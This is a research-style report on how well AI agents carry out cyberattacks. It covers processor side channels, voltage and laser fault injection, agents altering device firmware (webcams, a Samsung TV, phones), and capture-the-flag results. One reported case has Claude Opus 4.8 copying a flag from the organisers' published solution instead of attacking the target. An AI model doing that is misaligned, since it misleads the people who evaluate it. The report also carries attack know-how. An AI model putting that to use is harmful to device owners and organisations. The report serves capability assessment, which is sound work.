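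- **Mior, November 2026:** A team at ETH Zurich interfered with the server as it started up, so that part of the table protecting each machine's memory stayed empty. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).
- **Skyfall, November 2026:** A team at ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. As *SKYFALL* explains, AMD processors use a short code made from a memory address to predict where data is in the cache. Two addresses can have the same code, so an attacker can choose one that makes the processor briefly read somebody else's data.

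Only Skyfall is a side-channel attack in the strict sense. In StackWarp and Mior, the attacker changes what the machine does instead of only observing it.

Neither the abstracts of *Fuzzilicon* and *TREVEX* nor Theobald's account of StackWarp mentions a language model. The Hacker News attributes Mior and Skyfall to the two research teams. Language models may still have played a part, since researchers may use them to write code or analyse data without mentioning it. None of these projects tested a language model, so they do not show that one would have failed to find these flaws.

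*μRL* (Tol, Derya and Sunar, 2025) had already used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find new instruction sequences that leaked data. The program, which did not use a language model, ran sequences on two generations of Intel processors and used the processor's response to decide what to try next.

### Language models and known processor attacks

Direct tests of language models have set easier goals than finding a new flaw. Dipta and colleagues asked agents to write working versions of known cache and Spectre attacks. They used three models, the newest from July 2025. In one experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had to carry out a Spectre attack on an Arm server processor, and a run counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the secret:

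| Setup | Successful runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One agent with tools for measuring the hardware | 0 |
| The same agent with notes on how the attack works | 5 |
| Two agents with the notes but without the measuring tools | 1 |
| Two agents with both | 7 |

A single agent usually wrote code that looked right but had a missing or misplaced step. When no data leaked, it often attributed this to noise or the processor's defences rather than its own mistake. Adding a second agent to check the work helped only if that agent could measure what the processor was doing. With the full system, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in up to 100% of runs, and one working attack cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes.

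The score of zero is evidence of inability only for one 2025 model working without notes. Agents scored higher with notes, but those notes came from comparing failed attempts with attacks that already worked, so the higher scores are not evidence that agents can discover attacks.

*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu et al., 2026) tested a task closer to discovery. Its agents had to work out hidden properties of a processor that determine whether Spectre attacks are possible, such as how it predicts a program's next step. On a commercial chip whose public design let the researchers check the answers, a single agent was right in 17.5% of attempts. A team of five agents was right in 68.8%, and in 81.3% when a separate program also checked their evidence. All the agents used GLM-5.3-Flash, a low-cost model, so a stronger one might do better.

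That extra check helped correct a mistake about whether a simulated processor loads data before a program requests it. The feature was switched off, but the agents concluded that it was on after several tests showed that reading data in order was faster than reading it in a shuffled order. They had not measured whether data that the program had not yet requested was already in the cache. The checking program flagged the missing measurement and had the agents make it, which led them to the right answer.

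On a second commercial chip, the system reached conclusions about 23 of 26 properties, but no complete set of reference answers was available to check them against. Lyu and colleagues' agents took the measurements that usually come before a Spectre attack. Until now, these measurements have taken a specialist a lot of work on each new processor. The researchers report no new flaw.

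## Attacks on devices, firmware and chips in the attacker's hands

An attacker who holds a device can open it, attach wires to its circuit board, copy its software and make its chip malfunction. This can expose data that is unreachable over the internet. A person has to set up the device, but an AI agent can then do much of the rest, such as reading code, running tests and interpreting the results.

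There is much less evidence about physical attacks than about web or memory-corruption attacks. Most of it is single demonstrations on cheap or old devices, by people who already knew how to attack hardware. Few include a count of failures or a comparison of AI with a person working alone.

### The stages of a physical attack

Suppose a thief wants to extract the secret key from a smart door lock. The attack could have five stages:

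| Stage | What the attacker does | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain and open the device | Steals or buys the lock, buys some spares and removes the case | A person |
| Connect to it | Finds useful contacts on the circuit board and attaches wires or instruments | A person, perhaps with advice from an agent |
| Extract the firmware | Copies the lock's built-in software from its memory, or downloads an update from the maker | An agent if there is a download; otherwise a person may have to connect a reader |
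| Disturb the chip | Makes the chip skip a check, for example by briefly interrupting its power | An agent can run the attempts after a person has set up the equipment |
| Use the result | Reads out the key, or studies the firmware for flaws in other locks of the same model | Mostly an agent |

The last stage can make the earlier ones unnecessary for later attackers. MITRE's *TID-105* describes an attack in which a brief disturbance stopped a processor from setting one of its protections. The attackers then copied the processor's permanent start-up code and found a buffer overflow in it that let them run unauthorised firmware over USB. The maker could not patch devices it had already sold because nobody can change that code after the chip leaves the factory.

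Some device makers encrypt their firmware to keep people from studying it. The security company Bishop Fox reports that Claude broke the encryption on some firmware for SonicWall's network appliances. A senior researcher at Bishop Fox had previously done this by hand, and the company had published an account of that work, which may have been in Claude's training data.

### Five devices on one desk

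Attackers can skip the first two stages if the device already accepts commands over a cable or Wi-Fi. In August 2026, *Everything I own, owned* described how a security professional had Claude Opus 5 examine five accessories that happened to be within reach. The professional gave Claude each device's firmware and update program, let it communicate with the device, and asked it to find out how updates worked and whether the device had hidden features.

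| Device | Result | Claude's working time | Prompts from the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 webcam | Altered the firmware so that the recording light stayed off | 3.7 hours | 33 |
| ASUS monitor | Found almost no protection against altered firmware, but the author didn't risk installing any | 1.2 hours | 13 |
| Shure microphone | Found a hidden command system that can control the mute light separately from the microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 |
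| Elgato video capture device | Wrote a working update program overnight, without supervision | 1.5 hours | 10 |
| Elgato desk light | Found a way to turn off the check on updates over Wi-Fi, and the author then installed altered firmware | 2.4 hours | 10 |

Four of the five devices had no real protection against altered firmware, so Claude's main task was to work out undocumented update methods. That work is tedious for a person but doesn't require bypassing a defence.

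The desk light is better evidence of hacking ability, because it accepted only updates signed by Elgato. But it checked the signature only during an update, while the rest of its software was still running. Claude found that anyone on the same Wi-Fi network could change the light's memory and disable the check.

The author thinks attacks like these used to take so much work for each device model that people associated them with governments. The study doesn't measure how much work Claude saved, since nobody did the same tasks without it. Cheap devices are also easy for people to attack. *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), an account of AI-assisted work on a camera that costs less than €20, recommends the cheapest available internet camera to beginners because they will probably find something interesting.

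An attacker can sometimes attack an accessory without anyone handling it. *Everything I own, owned* points out that malware on an infected computer can already communicate with whatever the owner has plugged in. The malware could test an attack on the real device and install altered firmware.

### The Samsung television

*Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes a test by the security company Calif, in partnership with OpenAI. Calif's researchers had already broken into the television's browser and could run commands with the browser's limited rights. They asked OpenAI's Codex to gain full control of the television.

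They also gave Codex the source code for that family of televisions, a separate computer for building programs, and a tool for bypassing the television's ban on unsigned software. They did not tell it which flaw to look for. Codex found that one driver, software that gives programs access to hardware, let any program read and change any part of the television's memory. After testing this on a harmless area of memory, it found the system's record of which user was running the browser and changed the user to the administrator.

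Codex needed a lot of steering. It confused another computer with the television, asked the researchers to do work it could do itself, and made the television freeze. Phan doubts that it would have succeeded on its own.

The flaw may also have been old. A reader commented on Calif's blog that Samsung had fixed it in 2020 and that the update was still available. If so, the attack would have failed on an updated television. The test still shows that Codex could find a flaw in a large, unfamiliar codebase and exploit it on a real device, but Codex had help with several steps that a real attacker would have to do alone.

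### Tests on phones and routers

Modern phones have much stronger defences than a webcam or an old television. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark includes real phones and routers with their normal protections on. Irregular doesn't plant any flaws or tell the model where to look.

Each challenge sets a starting point and a goal. In one, the model controls an app without special permissions and has to steal a file from the phone's Downloads folder. In a harder one, it can only send the phone a text message and has to gain control that survives a restart. As in a capture-the-flag challenge, the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Between runs, Irregular resets the devices so that every model starts from the same state.

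Irregular reports that in one phone challenge, a model combined several previously unknown flaws to reach private information. This is stronger evidence than the television test because nobody gave the model a flaw or, as far as Irregular's description shows, steered it towards one. In the file challenge, models listed the phone's components that could read the file, extracted the code of the most promising ones and searched it for mistakes. In a text-message challenge, one model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant, though Irregular does not report that this worked.

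The benchmark also detects partial success. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name that a web browser has no legitimate way to discover. If the model mentions that name while attacking through the browser, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches its goal.

Irregular's account doesn't name the models or give success rates for phones or routers, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they work. All the phone attacks it describes are software attacks, and the models didn't open a phone or interfere with its chip. Irregular's staff had to build the racks that hold and reset the devices. Irregular plans to add accessories and embedded systems (computers inside other equipment) in later versions.

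### How fault injection works

If the software has no usable flaw, an attacker with the device in hand can try fault injection. Many chips use secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature each time the chip starts and refuses to run the firmware if the signature is wrong. A very short drop in the power supply, called a voltage glitch, can make the chip skip that check or misread its result. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers can have the same effect.

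The difficulty is finding a disturbance with the right start time, duration and strength. If it is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the chip crashes.

Suppose the equipment offers 1,000 start times, 50 lengths and 20 strengths, for a total of one million combinations. Suppose also that 100 of these can make the chip skip the check, and that each does so one time in ten. A random attempt then succeeds with probability

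(100 / 1,000,000) × 0.1 = 0.00001,

so the attacker needs about 100,000 attempts on average. At ten attempts a second, that takes a little under three hours. If the attacker doesn't know roughly when the chip performs the check, and has to cover 100 times as many start times, the average rises to almost twelve days.

These invented numbers are consistent with practitioners' experience. According to datanoisetv, an attack on a chip that others have already glitched can take hours, while one on a new chip can take weeks. Black Hat Asia's *When Flash Reveals Its Secrets* (2026) warns that glitching a chip without knowing when it checks the signature rarely works and may permanently damage the processor, so attackers may need spares.

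A program can search much faster than this by learning from each attempt. If one setting has no effect and a slightly stronger one crashes the chip, the useful settings may lie between them. *GlitchLab* (2026) tested two such methods on three units of the same device. Both caused the intended fault in every trial. The reference methods never got past a password check and needed many more attempts on the other programs.

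Laskov (2026), in *Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds*, gives the search times and attributes the work to researchers at Keysight, a maker of electronic test equipment:

| Goal | Time to find a working fault |
|---|---|
| Make the program take the wrong path | 2.2–4.1 seconds |
| Cause a useful error in AES encryption | 2.7–5.2 seconds |
| Get the device to accept a wrong password | 34–142 seconds |

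An attacker who causes an error during encryption can recover the key by comparing the correct and faulty results. In June 2026, Espressif acknowledged in its *Security Advisory Concerning AES Key Recovery Using Voltage Fault Injection on ESP32-S3* that a researcher had caused such errors in one of its chips.

The times in the table cover only the automatic search, not the work of preparing the equipment, and the target was a board made for practising these attacks. *How to make fault injection repeatable, reliable, and safe* (Laskov, 2026), an account of a talk by the hardware hacker Joe Grand, reports that Grand spent three years developing a dependable process for two families of chips, one of which includes the chip on that board. Those three years aren't directly comparable with GlitchLab's seconds, because Grand wanted a process that would succeed repeatedly without ruining the chip,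 whereas GlitchLab had to find a fault in a test program. *GlitchLab* recommends reporting the time to the first success separately from how reliably the attacker can repeat it.

*GlitchLab*'s conclusions don't mention a language model, and a search over three numbers doesn't obviously need one. A language model could be more useful for tasks such as writing the control software, reading the chip's documentation, and deciding what to try when the search finds nothing.

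### Claude Code and the ESP32

*Infosec Decoded Season 6 #35* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026), a security podcast's episode notes from May 2026, lists a post about giving Claude Code "glitch skills". According to the post's summary, Claude Code was used to "reproduce" a fault-injection attack that bypassed secure boot on an ESP32, a cheap Espressif chip with built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

The attack was already known. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Laid Bare* (2019) reports that a researcher known as LimitedResults had defeated the chip's secure boot and its encryption of stored firmware by glitching the power supply. So Claude could have learned from its training data that the attack was possible, which protection to target and what kind of disturbance to use. The phrase "glitch skills" suggests the authors also gave Claude specialised instructions.

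Finding a weakness in a new chip can take weeks, and the demonstration is little evidence of whether Claude could do it. Repeating a published attack still takes some work, because settings that suit one set of equipment may not suit another. If Claude chose the settings and interpreted the results, it did work that would otherwise have required a person with some experience. But the summary doesn't make clear who did what, how many attempts the attack took, or which version of the chip was attacked. The demonstration is a reasonable sign only that a coding agent can operate glitching equipment.

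### Laurie's and Keysight's talks

According to a summary of Laurie (2026), in *AI go Beep Boop!*, the well-known hardware hacker Adam Laurie told a conference on AI security that six weeks of automated glitching had failed on a chip, but that he succeeded in seven minutes after a conversation with ChatGPT. He then built a system in which AI directs the attack using a $7 circuit board, and demonstrated it on stage.

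The two times come from one person's experience with one problem. Laurie had spent six weeks learning about the chip before he asked ChatGPT, and may have needed only one more fact, which a colleague or a manual might also have supplied. A proper test would give several people of similar skill the same new chip, let half use AI, and record how many succeeded and how long they took. The live demonstration is firmer evidence that AI can direct an attack with very cheap equipment, but one successful run doesn't give a success rate.

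In *Glitching Edge AI*, Keysight researchers van Woudenberg and Velegalati used language-model agents to search for voltage-glitch settings. They attacked a chip that runs image recognition in devices such as cameras and drones. The glitches made the system miss objects that were there or detect objects that weren't, while the device otherwise kept working normally. The agents ran overnight, examining what the system detected after each glitch and adjusting the settings.

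This target suits a language model better than a password check, which only accepts or rejects the password. An image-recognition system can make many different mistakes, and only some of them may be useful to the attacker. But the published description of the talk gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether the agents searched faster than a method like GlitchLab's.

### Chips that resist glitching

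People can defeat some chips even when they have circuits that detect glitches. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller has glitch detectors and secure boot, and the company invited researchers to attack it. *Security through Transparency* describes five successful attacks, using voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers.

Raspberry Pi then released a revised version. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how researchers defeated that version too. They used a special microscope to detect faint light from the running chip, which showed them where to aim a laser. The laser pulses turned a disabled testing feature back on, and the researchers used it to read a protected secret. The attack required damaging the chip's packaging and using laboratory equipment that cost about $250,000.

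A secure element is a chip designed to protect secrets. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that a laser made one such chip accept unauthorised firmware, but that its secret storage stayed secure. Experts can also fail completely. Laskov's *Fault injection attacks on the Snapdragon 845* reports that Ambre Iooss tried and failed to run unsigned code on that phone chip, which dates from around 2019.

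There appears to be no published trial in which a language model ran a physical attack on a secure element, and no benchmark that scores models on fault injection. Such a benchmark would be expensive to build, because every model would need the same equipment and identical chips, some of which the tests would destroy. The lack of trials is not evidence that models would fail. An agent might do well at choosing where to aim a laser, but a person would still have to buy the laser and prepare the chip.

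Researchers have mostly applied language models to chip designs before manufacture, rather than to finished chips. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews work on using the models to write designs, find bugs in them and detect hidden malicious circuits. It also describes a contest in which people with little hardware experience used AI to find flaws in designs and add malicious circuits.

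### Finding weak points in a chip's code

Studying a design can still help with physical attacks, because it can show which checks have no backup. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used agents to examine the firmware and circuit designs of three open-source projects. Each project provides a root of trust, the part of a computer that checks all the other software at start-up.

Code that resists fault injection can look badly written. It may check the same condition twice in a row, so that an attacker who skips one check still faces the other. It may also store "yes" and "no" as two long, very different numbers instead of 1 and 0, so that changing a single bit can't turn one into the other. An agent that doesn't know why these precautions exist may report them as mistakes, or fail to notice where one is missing. MacDonald and colleagues therefore gave their agents a summary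 of each project's rules and the attacks the project was supposed to resist.

The agents found 64 previously unknown bugs that the projects' maintainers confirmed as relevant to security. Some are flaws that an attacker could exploit through software alone, and others are missing precautions that would matter only in combination with something like a physical attack. The agents ran all their tests in simulations or on development computers, and MacDonald and colleagues don't claim to have demonstrated either kind of bug on a finished chip.

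They also tested the system on 34 known bugs that developers fixed after the models' training data ended. Gemini 4 Argon found 17 and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash found 10. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the search agents found 18, but the review agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. Improving the review step could therefore help as much as improving the search.

Defenders have an advantage here because they have the designs and can fix them before production. An attacker can use the same method on an open-source chip, and finding a missing precaution could help them decide where to aim a glitch. With a closed chip, the attacker usually has no access to the circuit design and first has to extract the firmware, which may require a physical attack.

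## Why AI does better at some attacks than others

A fair comparison of the classes would give one model equally hard tasks from each, with the same time and tools. Nobody has published such a test for all five classes. Some tests cover two or three of them, and hacking competitions report results by category, but neither gives a simple ranking.

### Tests that cover several classes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on self-contained hacking tasks, including web attacks and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). It rates each task by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI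 estimated that the task length models could handle at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. Of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five.

These figures are totals, with no breakdown by attack class. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but it divides results only by difficulty.

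Irregular does give average success rates by domain, for 22 medium and hard tasks:

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | 98% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 92% |
| Avoiding detection | 56% | 54% |

The middle row combines exploit building, code review, reverse engineering and cryptography, so it can't show whether the models were better at one than another. The models were most clearly weak at avoiding detection, which attackers may need to do in any class of attack.

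In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, all seven top-ranked agents did worst at finding flaws in code, scoring 55% to 66%, while their web scores ranged from 67% to 91%. Two agents with the same scaffold had opposite strengths. One scored 75% on web security and 83% on cloud security, and the other scored 91% on web and 67% on cloud. So the ranking of attack classes depends partly on the model. The low code scores may only mean that Wiz chose harder tasks for that category.

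### Competition results by category

In hacking competitions, the "binary exploitation" category mostly covers memory-corruption attacks on compiled programs, and "forensics" covers recovering information from files or recordings. *CTFusion* (2026) gives success rates for agents that were built on older models, such as GPT-4.1, and had three attempts at each of 180 challenges. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) timed their own agent, CAI, against people on a different set of 54 challenges.

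| Category | Older agents' average success | CAI's total time | Humans' total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 18% | 9 minutes | 4.8 days |
| Web | 18% | 9 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| Binary exploitation | 11% | 27.6 hours | 21.5 hours |
| Cryptography | 10% | 2.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Forensics | 5% | 7 minutes | 4.7 days |

In both sets of results, AI did better at web challenges than at binary exploitation and cryptography, which matches the usual picture of 2025. But forensics was the agents' worst category in one set and among CAI's fastest in the other. The human times are also suspect, because people took almost ten days in total on the challenges labelled "very easy" and about three hours on those labelled "insane". The times probably include long idle periods.

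The difficulty of the puzzles can matter more than their category. In a March 2025 contest made up entirely of cryptography and reverse engineering, four AI teams solved 19 of the 20 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Anthropic, whose model was among the four, says the one task every AI team missed was also the one the fewest human teams solved.

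In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human teams and to teams using AI agents. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 1.68 times the human rate in forensics and 5.15 times in secure coding (repairing vulnerable programs). Such a ratio can be high because people did badly, so it is a poor measure of what is easy for AI, and the AI agents' failures are more informative. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) lists three challenges that no AI agent solved, although the best human team solved them all. Two of the three were binary exploitation challenges.

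That gap narrowed within months. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report that language models solved every binary-exploitation challenge except one, an attack on the Linux kernel, in the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a hard international contest. At another contest, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one came as a file of about eight gigabytes, one was a video game on a physical console, and one required persuading the organisers in person.

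Contest organisers disagree about how well AI handles binary exploitation. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax (2026) lists it among the categories that were hardest for AI at that year's Ph0wn contest. Fewer than 30% of the Ph0wn players who gave feedback had a paid AI account, which may explain the disagreement. On one set of challenges, one team reported that AI had done everything, while three others said it had not helped at all.

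### A clear success check

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) argues that capture-the-flag contests suit AI because the goal is unambiguous, the program is small, feedback is immediate and mistakes do little harm. Players have also published many solutions for models to learn from. The same features might explain why AI does better at some real attacks than others.

An automatic success check makes it affordable to fail many times. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and works one time in 1,000. If a program can recognise the success, the attacker pays about $1,000 for it. If a person has to spend $50 worth of time reviewing each attempt, the same success costs $51,000. In general,

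cost per success = (a + r) / p,

where a is the cost of an attempt, r the cost of checking it and p the chance that it works. This fits the weak results on business-logic flaws, which are hard to confirm automatically.

Being able to check an attack quickly doesn't make it more likely to succeed. An attacker can test a cipher key by trying to decrypt a message with it, yet no AI has broken a widely used cipher at full strength. If the attacker guesses a 128-bit key at random, the chance of success on each guess, p, is 1 in 2^128, so even instant checking makes no practical difference. Quick checking isn't always necessary either, since the attack on seven-round AES worked even though people took nearly a month to confirm it.

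AES may also have no practical weakness to find. Human experts have failed to break the full cipher for 25 years, so AI's failure to break it doesn't show that AI is worse than people at cryptanalysis. Mythos Preview did better than human experts had against a version of AES reduced to seven rounds.

### Feedback along the way

AI agents also do better when they can tell a near miss from a complete failure. A website answers every request, and an agent can learn from a slightly different error message that it is on the right track. But decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces nonsense, just as a completely wrong key does.

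Being able to check each step matters more as the number of steps grows. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If it learns only at the end whether the attack worked, it succeeds with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. If it can check each step and try it up to three times, it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and completes the attack about 97% of the time.

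The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested on its 32-step simulated network attack finished it in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%. Exploit building also consists of many dependent steps, which may be partly why AI improved at it so suddenly in 2026.

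AI is still less reliable at long attacks than at single tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28% on Irregular's long scenarios, compared with 91% on finding and exploiting individual flaws.

Kernel exploitation is a good test of this explanation because success is easy to confirm but failed attempts give few clues. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview did much worse on the kernel than on ordinary programs, which fits the explanation, but GPT-5.5 did only slightly worse. Poor feedback probably makes kernel attacks harder, but something else must explain the difference between the two models.

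### Information, tools and equipment

Language models work best when everything they need is available as text. Compiled programs used to be hard for them because they are long strings of machine instructions. Macaulay and colleagues say this difficulty disappeared once agents could run decompilers, which turn those instructions back into something like source code, and debuggers, which show what a program is doing as it runs. Withholding a challenge's source code now makes it less fun for human players but hardly slows the AI down.

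A tool can also produce too much text. 0ca thinks agents struggled with binary exploitation partly because their debugger's long output filled the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Anthropic saw an extreme case in a 2025 network-defense contest, where one server displayed an animated text aquarium whenever someone logged in. The animation filled Claude's context window, and each time Claude restarted from a summary, it lost the information that it had been trying to log in. A person would have ignored the animation, so the weakness was more in the interface than in Claude's knowledge of security.

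AI systems still rely heavily on traditional tools to find memory bugs. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams' systems spent $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models and the rest on other computing, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. AI is good at finding these bugs partly because of decades of work on fuzzers and sanitizers.

Fault injection gives quick feedback, but somebody has to set up the equipment first. AI therefore does worse at physical attacks than web attacks partly because it lacks physical access, which a more intelligent model would not fix by itself. cryptax found that challenges on machines with no network connection resisted AI well, but warned that organisers have to watch for serial and USB ports, which can give an agent access again.

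### Published examples

Models may also do better at attacks that their training data covers more heavily. Macaulay and colleagues use this to explain why models are unexpectedly good at browser exploitation, which is among the hardest tasks for people in these contests. Browsers attract a lot of security research, and the published work becomes training data. Experienced players told Include Security that AI had so far been less successful at puzzles about breaking symmetric ciphers because fewer people had published solutions.

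Results on older puzzles also suggest that familiarity helps agents. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents solved 14.4% of a well-known set of challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder. But in the test where restoring the names of familiar web applications nearly doubled agents' success at finding flaws in them, the applications stayed the same.

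The amount of published material doesn't fully determine which attacks a model can carry out. Researchers have written more about AES than about almost any other cipher, but none of them has described a practical attack on all ten rounds. Mythos Preview, however, exploited one V8 bug with a technique that, according to Lee, no public source described.

Of these explanations, feedback at each step and access to the target fit the most cases. Success checks and published examples also help, but both are available for AES, which remains unbroken.

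### Gaps that come from the way people measure

Some of the apparent gaps exist because people have tested AI more on some kinds of attack than on others. Companies pay for flaws found in their live websites, which gave XBOW a reason to attack them and a public leaderboard to compete on, while side-channel attacks have no similar leaderboard.

Spending has also differed widely between types of attack. Anthropic spent about $100,000 of model time on each of its main cryptographic results, on HAWK and AES. The search that found 39 new ways to monitor activity on an iPhone cost about $1.76. Side-channel attacks may look like a weak area for AI partly because nobody has reported spending close to $100,000 on them.

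Models also score lower when they refuse a task or give up early. GPT-5.5 made no progress on ExploitGym with its safeguards on, and Claude models gave up early on both ExploitGym and AES. Models probably learn from their training data which problems people consider hopeless. If so, giving up will lower their scores most on the types of attack that people consider hardest.

Limits on time and money can matter more than the type of attack. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives a top score of 82% in November 2025 on Cybench, a common set of capture-the-flag challenges. Milner and colleagues tested six newer models on Cybench in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the median model got the flag in 36% of runs. They limited each attempt to $3 and used a different scaffold, and some runs failed to reach the target because of network errors.

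Even a correct flag may not reflect a successful attack. Milner and colleagues examined 1,056 flags that agents had obtained across four sets of challenges:

| How the agent got the flag | Share |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the answer by reasoning, which a person confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

On Cybench, the last group made up 31%. Most of these flags had been left where the agent could read them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. All six models solved a difficult cryptography challenge called "robust_cbc" without breaking any encryption, because the flag was exposed. A category with several badly built puzzles could therefore look easy for AI.

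Failure at one class of attack can also hide ability at another. AISI built a range called Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it, but AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. A later version of the model completed the whole range in three of ten attempts. No benchmark exists for fault injection, so there are no results to interpret.

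### When each class had its first strong result

This table gives the first strong public result for each kind of attack in 2025 and 2026. "Strong" means many successes, or one success against a target that experts had taken seriously.

| Kind of attack | Date | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | June 2025 | XBOW led HackerOne's US leaderboard | People reviewed every report |
| Finding memory bugs | August 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge systems found 54 planted flaws | Ordinary fuzzers could find many of them |
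| Flaws in cryptographic software | April 2026 | wolfSSL fixed a certificate-forgery flaw found by Claude | A coding mistake, not a broken cipher |
| Exploiting memory bugs | May 2026 | Mythos Preview ran code through 18 of 41 V8 flaws | The flaws were already public |
| Cipher and signature design | July 2026 | Mythos Preview halved HAWK's strength and sped up an attack on seven-round AES | No widely used scheme fell |
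| Side channels | 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro helped find 39 new signals on iPhones | They reveal activity, not keys |
| Fault injection | None yet | Claude Code helped repeat a known attack on an ESP32 chip (May 2026) | The published summary leaves Claude's share of the work unclear |

On these dates, exploit building came 11 months after web attacks, and cryptanalysis came 13 months after them. The gaps have narrowed quickly for attacks that an agent can carry out entirely in software, but not for fault injection.

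The exact order is less certain. Google's Big Sleep found a real memory bug in November 2024, seven months before XBOW topped the leaderboard, so anyone who counts Big Sleep's find as a strong result would put memory bugs first. It is more certain that finding memory bugs comes before exploiting them, because models tested on both were consistently better at finding them.

Publication dates also lag behind ability. Irregular says GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities found in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had earlier reported that success on its hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Those tasks included exploit development and unfamiliar cryptography, although the success rates are averages across several models and scaffolds. Low-level ability was therefore probably improving well before the public results of spring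 2026, and its real lag behind web attacks may have been shorter than 11 months.

Outside assessments can go out of date just as fast. In July 2026, Macaulay and colleagues wrote that language models still consistently failed against advanced lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme, that same month.

Knowing only that a target is a website or a cipher is becoming a poor guide to whether AI can break it, because large differences remain within each class as the classes draw closer together. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested agents on 30 web challenges covering 14 types of flaw. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the agents they had designed for the task, and all of them struggled with the same types. In Hack The Box's contest, 0ca's agent solved a web challenge rated "hard" but failed one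 rated "easy". In cryptography, agents can find a missing check in a library but cannot break full AES.

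## Which systems AI could breach

If an AI is weak at one class of attack, that protects a target only if the attacker has to use that class. A steel front door won't keep burglars out of a house with an open kitchen window, but a safe inside can still protect the valuables because burglars have to open it to reach them, however they got in.

### Alternative paths and required steps

Suppose a company keeps customer records on a server in its office. An attacker who goes in through the company's website has to take over the site, which works with probability 0.6, and then move from the site to the records, which works with probability 0.3. The whole web path therefore works with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The attacker could also send someone to tamper with the server, which works with probability 0.02. If the two paths are independent, the chance that at least one works is

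1 − (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.20.

Improving the two paths has very different effects:

| Change | Web path | Physical path | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Physical attack twice as likely to work | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Second web step twice as likely to work | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Doubling an AI's skill at physical attacks would barely increase the danger, because attackers already have a better way to break in.

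If the company encrypts the records with a key that never leaves a secure chip, the attacker must complete the two web steps and the physical attack. The chance of success falls to 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0036, or about one in 280. Even an attacker who never failed at the web steps would succeed only 2% of the time.

The steps in a real attack are seldom independent. A company that neglects its website may also neglect its locks, so the same companies tend to be open to both attacks. A required physical step is therefore less of an obstacle than multiplying the probabilities of each step suggests.

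The same target can need different attacks depending on what the attacker wants:

| Target | Usual way in | When a harder step becomes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Public website or cloud service | Web attack | The attacker has to cross from one cloud customer's machine to another's |
| Smart contract | A mistake in the contract's logic | The contract's own code is sound, so the attacker has to break the cryptography it relies on |
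| Browser or phone | Memory corruption | The phone is locked and its software has no usable flaw |
| Company network | Web attack, known flaw or stolen password | A security team is watching, so the attacker has to avoid detection |
| Industrial control system | The company's office network | The attacker wants to affect the equipment and has to understand how it works |
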